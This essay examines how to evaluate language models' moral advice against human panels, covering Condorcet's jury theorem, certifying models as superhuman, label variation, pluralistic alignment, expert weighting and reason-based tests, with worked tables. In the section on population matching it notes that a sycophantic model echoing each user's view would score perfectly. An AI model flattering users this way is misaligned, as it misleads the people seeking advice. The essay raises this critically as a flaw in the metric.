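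A rubric can reward a model for discussing the right considerations, but the people who write the test have usually supplied them already. In a survey of 69 papers from 2020 to 2025, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar found that evaluations mainly test whether models can match human judgments on carefully curated scenarios. They argue that such tests may not capture the moral reasoning that models need in real use.

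One reason is that whoever writes a scenario has already recognised the moral problem and chosen the details that bear on it. A model can then do well by commenting on every detail it receives. People making real requests often haven't done this work. Someone may ask for help rewording a message to a sister without seeing that the message breaks a promise, and a good adviser would have to notice this.

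Letters from the public are better in this respect than one-line test items. In one of the Danish dilemmas, a museum employee complains that her boss gives a colleague all the interesting tasks, and adds that he writes inappropriate comments under the colleague's bikini pictures. She presents this as unfair to herself. An attentive adviser might see that the colleague could be the one who needs help, but would get credit for noticing this only if the panel or the rubric's author had noticed it too.

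Even these letters have been edited, and those in the Danish dataset have also been processed by a language model. Annotators who compared 300 of the Danish dataset's written-out dilemmas with the broadcasts found that 47 lacked information that would have changed their own advice. The guests had heard this information, but the tested models weren't given it. When it is missing, the best reply may be to ask the person who wrote in, but that would probably add nothing to the model's agreement with the panel, because a question isn't a suggested action.

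## What human agreement can stand for in ethics

No biopsy can show which judges of a moral dilemma were right. What a model's agreement with them means therefore depends on why they disagree, and researchers and philosophers have understood that disagreement in four main ways:

- **Error.** Each dilemma has a right answer, and judges disagree because some of them miss it.
- **Plurality.** Several answers are legitimate, and a model should represent them.
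- **Competence.** Some judges are better than others, so their verdicts deserve more weight.
- **Reasons.** Agreement on verdicts is beside the point, because advice is only as good as the reasons behind it.

A person can hold more than one of these views, for example that every dilemma has a right answer and that some judges are better at finding it.

### Disagreement as error

The best-known argument for trusting a majority is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out its assumptions: one of two options is correct, every judge has the same chance, above one half, of choosing it, and the judges are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these conditions, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the panel grows, with the probability approaching 1.

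With 25 judges who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right if at least 13 of them are:

P = Σ C(25, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(25 − *k*), summed over *k* from 13 to 25 = 0.846

The theorem is much less encouraging if its assumptions fail.

| Each judge's chance of being right | 1 judge | 5 judges | 25 judges | 101 judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on every dilemma | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
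| 70% on three quarters of dilemmas, 30% on the rest | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| 40% on every dilemma | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.02 |

In the middle row, the average judge is right 60% of the time, but on some dilemmas most judges are wrong. On a forum, this could happen because everyone reads only the poster's account. Shared evidence or a shared outlook is enough to correlate the judges' errors, even if they don't influence each other. However many judges vote, the majority will be right on only three quarters of the dilemmas.

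In the bottom row, each judge is right less than half the time, and adding judges makes the majority almost certain to be wrong. In a society where most people approved of slavery, polling more people would only have confirmed the mistake. The top and bottom rows would also produce the same votes, a 60/40 split on every dilemma, so the votes alone can't show which row applies.

The theorem also requires a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this answer doesn't have to be a moral truth independent of what people think. It could be a norm that a community had already settled on. A majority would then be evidence of what that norm is, but a critic could still ask whether the norm is good.

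### Certifying a model as better than its judges

If each dilemma has a right answer, a model might find it more often than people do. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) shows how researchers could establish this using only human labels, by comparing two bounds.

The upper bound concerns people. Two judges who are both right must agree, so their rate of agreement is at least the chance that both are right. If one judge being right doesn't make the other less likely to be right, that chance is at least the product of their accuracies. For equally accurate judges, this gives

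average judge's accuracy ≤ √(pairwise agreement)

The rate at which the model matches the panel's majority is a lower bound on the model's accuracy if, when the majority is wrong, the model is more likely to give the right answer than to repeat the majority's error. If this lower bound exceeds the upper bound on people's accuracy, the model is more accurate than the average judge.

Xu and colleagues checked both assumptions on tasks with known answers. The assumptions held when ten crowd workers named the most common colour or shape in each of 100 images. The researchers then applied the method to a test of whether one sentence follows from another. People's accuracy was at most about 88%, while the best model matched the majority label 92% of the time, so the researchers certified the model as better than the average annotator.

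In the 100-dilemma example, pairwise agreement is 0.67, so the average judge can be right at most 82% of the time. A model that always gives the popular verdict matches the majority of 25 judges 92% of the time. With 1,000 dilemmas in the same mix, the method would certify this model with more than 99% confidence.

| Where the popular verdict is wrong | Model is right | Average judge is right |
|---|---|---|
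| Nowhere | 100% | 75% |
| On 32 of every 50 split dilemmas | 68% | 69% |
| On all split dilemmas | 50% | 65% |

The votes are identical in all three rows, so the model would receive the same certificate each time. The certificate would be false in the last two rows, because there the model repeats the majority's errors instead of correcting them. A language model learns from what people write, so it may well share their errors.

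Xu and colleagues recommend checking the assumptions on a small set of items with known answers. For moral dilemmas, the nearest equivalent would be cases that hardly anyone disputes, such as an unprovoked assault. But people who judge an assault correctly may still be misled about a quarrel between friends. Nobody has an independent way to check whether the assumptions hold for divisive dilemmas.

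### Disagreement as legitimate plurality

Language researchers have developed the plurality view under the name human label variation. Plank (2022) proposed the term in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* to describe plausible differences between annotators rather than careless mistakes. Plank prefers "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all hold. A majority vote makes more sense for deciding whether a picture contains a bird than for deciding whether a comment is toxic. Plank therefore asks researchers to publish every annotator's labels and to score models against the whole distribution of labels as well as the majority label.

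Perspectivism, a closely related approach, keeps annotators' views separate when training and testing models. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) explains the concern behind it, which is that combining labels can favour the majority's perspective and hide annotators' uncertainty.

The claim that both views are legitimate can mean different things. A relativist might say that the poster in the twig dispute is at fault by one person's standards but not by another's, and that neither person is mistaken. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar make a more modest claim, taken from the philosopher John Rawls, that reasonable people can disagree about most complex moral problems and that nobody has access to a ground truth that would settle them. Either position gives a researcher reason not to treat the minority's verdicts as noise.

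In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) propose a test of whether annotators are aiming at one shared truth or have stable views of their own. They used data from four annotators who had looked at 500 pairs of sentences, judged whether one sentence in each pair followed from the other, and explained their answers. Two months later, the same people reviewed all the labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them.

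The annotators usually accepted the labels they reviewed. Chew and colleagues estimated why acceptance varied. Of the variation they could attribute to a source, about half came from how strict the reviewer was, 40% from the sentence pair, and 10% from particular people being more or less inclined to accept each other's labels. The researchers conclude that the data fit individual truths better than a single shared truth.

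This seems too strong. There were only four reviewers, and a strict reviewer may have the same idea of the right answer as a lenient one. The pattern that most suggests separate viewpoints, in which certain people consistently accept each other's labels, made up only a tenth of the total. Chew and colleagues warn that even this pattern could arise if people share a shortcut, or if some are experts and others novices.

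Their data collection would still suit moral dilemmas well. If a judge reviews an anonymous minority verdict months later and still accepts it as their own view, the verdict probably wasn't a slip. If judges from the majority also find it reasonable, that supports the plurality view better than a 60/40 vote does.

### Whose views, and in which conversation

A researcher who wants a model to represent people's views must choose which people. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) separates this choice from the question of how the model should handle disagreement. A model can match a population's overall distribution of views and still misrepresent particular groups within it.

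Convenience often determines whose judgments are used. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Delphi, an early system for moral judgments, learned from 1.75 million human judgments, mostly from educated crowd workers in the United States. Later training can further shift whose views a model reflects. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models trained on human feedback moved closer to the opinions of liberal, richer and more educated people, and reflected those of older and religious adults less.

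Including more people doesn't remove the choice. Suppose the forum divides 60 to 40 on each split dilemma and an equally large second community divides 40 to 60. Together they divide 50 to 50. A model that reproduced this combined distribution would be 10 points off for both communities and present each dilemma as evenly balanced, although each community has a clear majority view.

It is also unclear why advice to one person should mirror the spread of opinion in a population. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example that if 70% of people hold an opinion, a distributionally pluralistic model should express it 70% of the time. If 100 people sent in the story about the twig insult, such a model would tell about 54 of them that they were at fault and 46 that they weren't. Together the replies would accurately represent public opinion,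 but chance would determine which verdict each person got.

A good match with the population's views can hide flattery. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) points out that a model that repeats every user's view back to them will reproduce the distribution of views among its users. It would therefore get a perfect distributional score. Even *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), which presents a method for representing a range of preferences, says that mirroring the population may be inappropriate on highly contested issues, where a neutral answer is often safer.

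Overton pluralism, in which the model presents all the reasonable views in a single reply, seems better suited to advice. The poster would learn that some people find the comeback harsh and others think the friend started it, and could then consider both views. But someone has to decide which views are reasonable. If 10% of people dissent on a clear dilemma, we can't tell from their number whether they are prejudiced or have noticed something that everyone else overlooked.

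### Giving better judges more weight

If some judges are better than others, a simple majority vote wastes the better judges' ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that adding less competent people to a panel can make its majority less reliable. But a majority of weaker judges can still outperform one expert. An expert must be right more than 65% of the time to outperform the majority of three independent judges who are each right 60% of the time, and more than 85% of the time to outperform the majority of 25 such judges.

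The evidence suggests that professional ethicists, the obvious candidates for expert judges, are no more consistent in their moral judgments than other people. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave philosophers and other people the same moral scenarios in different orders. The order affected the philosophers' verdicts about as much as everyone else's. In a 2015 follow-up, changes in wording also affected philosophers no less than other academics, even philosophers who reported expertise on the issues in question.

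These experiments show that training doesn't remove an error that is easy to measure. They used stylised cases such as the trolley problem, so they don't show that ethicists give poor advice about everyday conflicts. Consistency alone doesn't establish competence, because a judge who blames every poster is perfectly consistent.

Philosophers may be better at identifying what matters in a dilemma than at reaching stable verdicts. MoReBench relies on this ability, since experts wrote its criteria. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, found that 44% of the experts' rubrics broke the benchmark's own rule that criteria should be general. Rewriting the rubrics to follow the rule raised models' scores by an average of 18.4 points, so some of the models' apparent weakness came from how the experts had written the rubrics.

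Zhu and Lazar also had models write rubrics for 100 of the dilemmas. Rubrics by Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 84% to 89% of the content of the philosophers' rubrics. The researchers conclude that models recognise most of the relevant considerations. However, Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, covered 86%. Either this part of moral reasoning is easy, or the measure hardly distinguishes strong models from weak ones. It would help to know how much of one philosopher's rubric another philosopher's would cover.

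The competence view needs a way to identify better judges that doesn't depend on how often they agree with others. Otherwise, as with Dawid and Skene's method, a consistent minority can lose its influence simply for being a minority. Researchers could instead give more weight to judges who know the relevant facts, have no personal stake and give the same verdict when asked again. These are plausible signs of good judgment, but they don't settle whether honesty should come before kindness.

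The philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people may be more competent in politics, but rejects rule by experts because nobody can identify those people beyond reasonable doubt. The objection is weaker for advice, which people are free to ignore. It still applies, though, because a company that chooses a few experts for a popular chatbot could influence millions of private decisions.

### Judging advice by its reasons

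All the approaches so far compare verdicts. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, argue that predicting people's moral judgments is different from reasoning well about morality. Similarly, a system that perfectly predicted people's answers to maths problems, including their mistakes, would be poor at maths.

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes the same distinction as one between moral performance and moral competence. A model performs well if its answers are morally acceptable, and it is competent if it can produce them for morally appropriate reasons. The difference matters in practice because a model that has only learned which answers people like may fail in an unfamiliar situation. In a *Nature* paper described by the University of Alabama at Birmingham, researchers argue that demonstrated competence is "likely to be the best evidence for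 reliable moral performance at scale".

Experiments by Kilov and colleagues, summarised in MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, show that a good score may not carry over to new material. On standard short scenarios, models generally outperformed people without special training. The researchers then wrote new scenarios that buried the morally relevant facts among irrelevant details, and several models did significantly worse than people. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now old, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current models. But the standard scenarios had made the tested models look better than they were, because whoever wrote those scenarios had already picked out the relevant facts.

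Most studies still score models' verdicts. Of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, 52 compared models' verdicts with a reference, while only 10 checked whether the verdicts fell within a reasonable range. Snoswell's team would prefer to test whether a model avoids clearly unreasonable verdicts, gives adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike and makes only understandable mistakes. None of the 69 papers tested whether the reasons a model gave had led to its verdict.

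A majority verdict may not rest on a coherent set of reasons. Suppose three judges agree that a woman is at fault only if she made a promise and had no excuse for breaking it.

| | She made a promise | She had no excuse | She is at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority answers are that she broke a promise, had no excuse, and isn't at fault. A model that matched the majority on all three questions would give contradictory answers.

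Critics of verdict scores still need someone to decide which reasons are good. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* objects that existing tests of moral reasoning still depend on human standards, and proposes measuring structural conditions instead. But a model can be consistent and still have terrible values. *Position* (2026) argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations rather than their flaws, which explains why a common prejudice shouldn't guide conduct. People's aspirations differ too, so this doesn't end the disagreement.

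Predicting what people think is also part of giving good advice. Someone who wants to repair a friendship after an insult needs to know how the friend is likely to see it, even if the friend is being unfair. An adviser can use that prediction without assuming the friend is right about who was wrong.

### What 75% against 67% would show

Suppose a model agrees with a randomly chosen judge 75% of the time, while two judges agree with each other 67% of the time.

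On the error view, this could mean that the model is more accurate than people, but a researcher who claims this has to assume that people are right more often than not. If all dilemmas are equally hard, each has two possible verdicts and everyone's errors are independent, the figures are consistent with judges being right 79% of the time and the model 93%, but equally consistent with judges being right 21% of the time and the model 7%.

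Someone who holds the plurality view could count the same result against the model. A model that gave verdicts in the same proportions as people would score 67%. To reach 75%, the model must side with majorities more often than people do, so it under-represents the minority. If the goal is to explain all the reasonable views to each user, the score is uninformative, because the scoring allows only one verdict per reply.

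On the competence view, the result depends on whether the better judges agree with the rest. Suppose a fifth of the judges in the 100-dilemma example are especially competent. They vote like everyone else on the clear dilemmas, but 70% of them favour the unpopular verdict on the split ones. The model that always gives the popular verdict still agrees with judges in general 75% of the time, but it agrees with the competent ones only 60% of the time. The competent judges agree with each other 70% of the time, so measured against them, the model's apparent advantage would become a 10-point deficit.

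Someone who judges advice by its reasons can't tell from either percentage whether the model understands the dilemmas. Machidon and colleagues found that people and models can reach the same verdict for different reasons. A model could reach 75% by repeating popular opinion, while another might score below 67% because it accounted for something most judges had missed.
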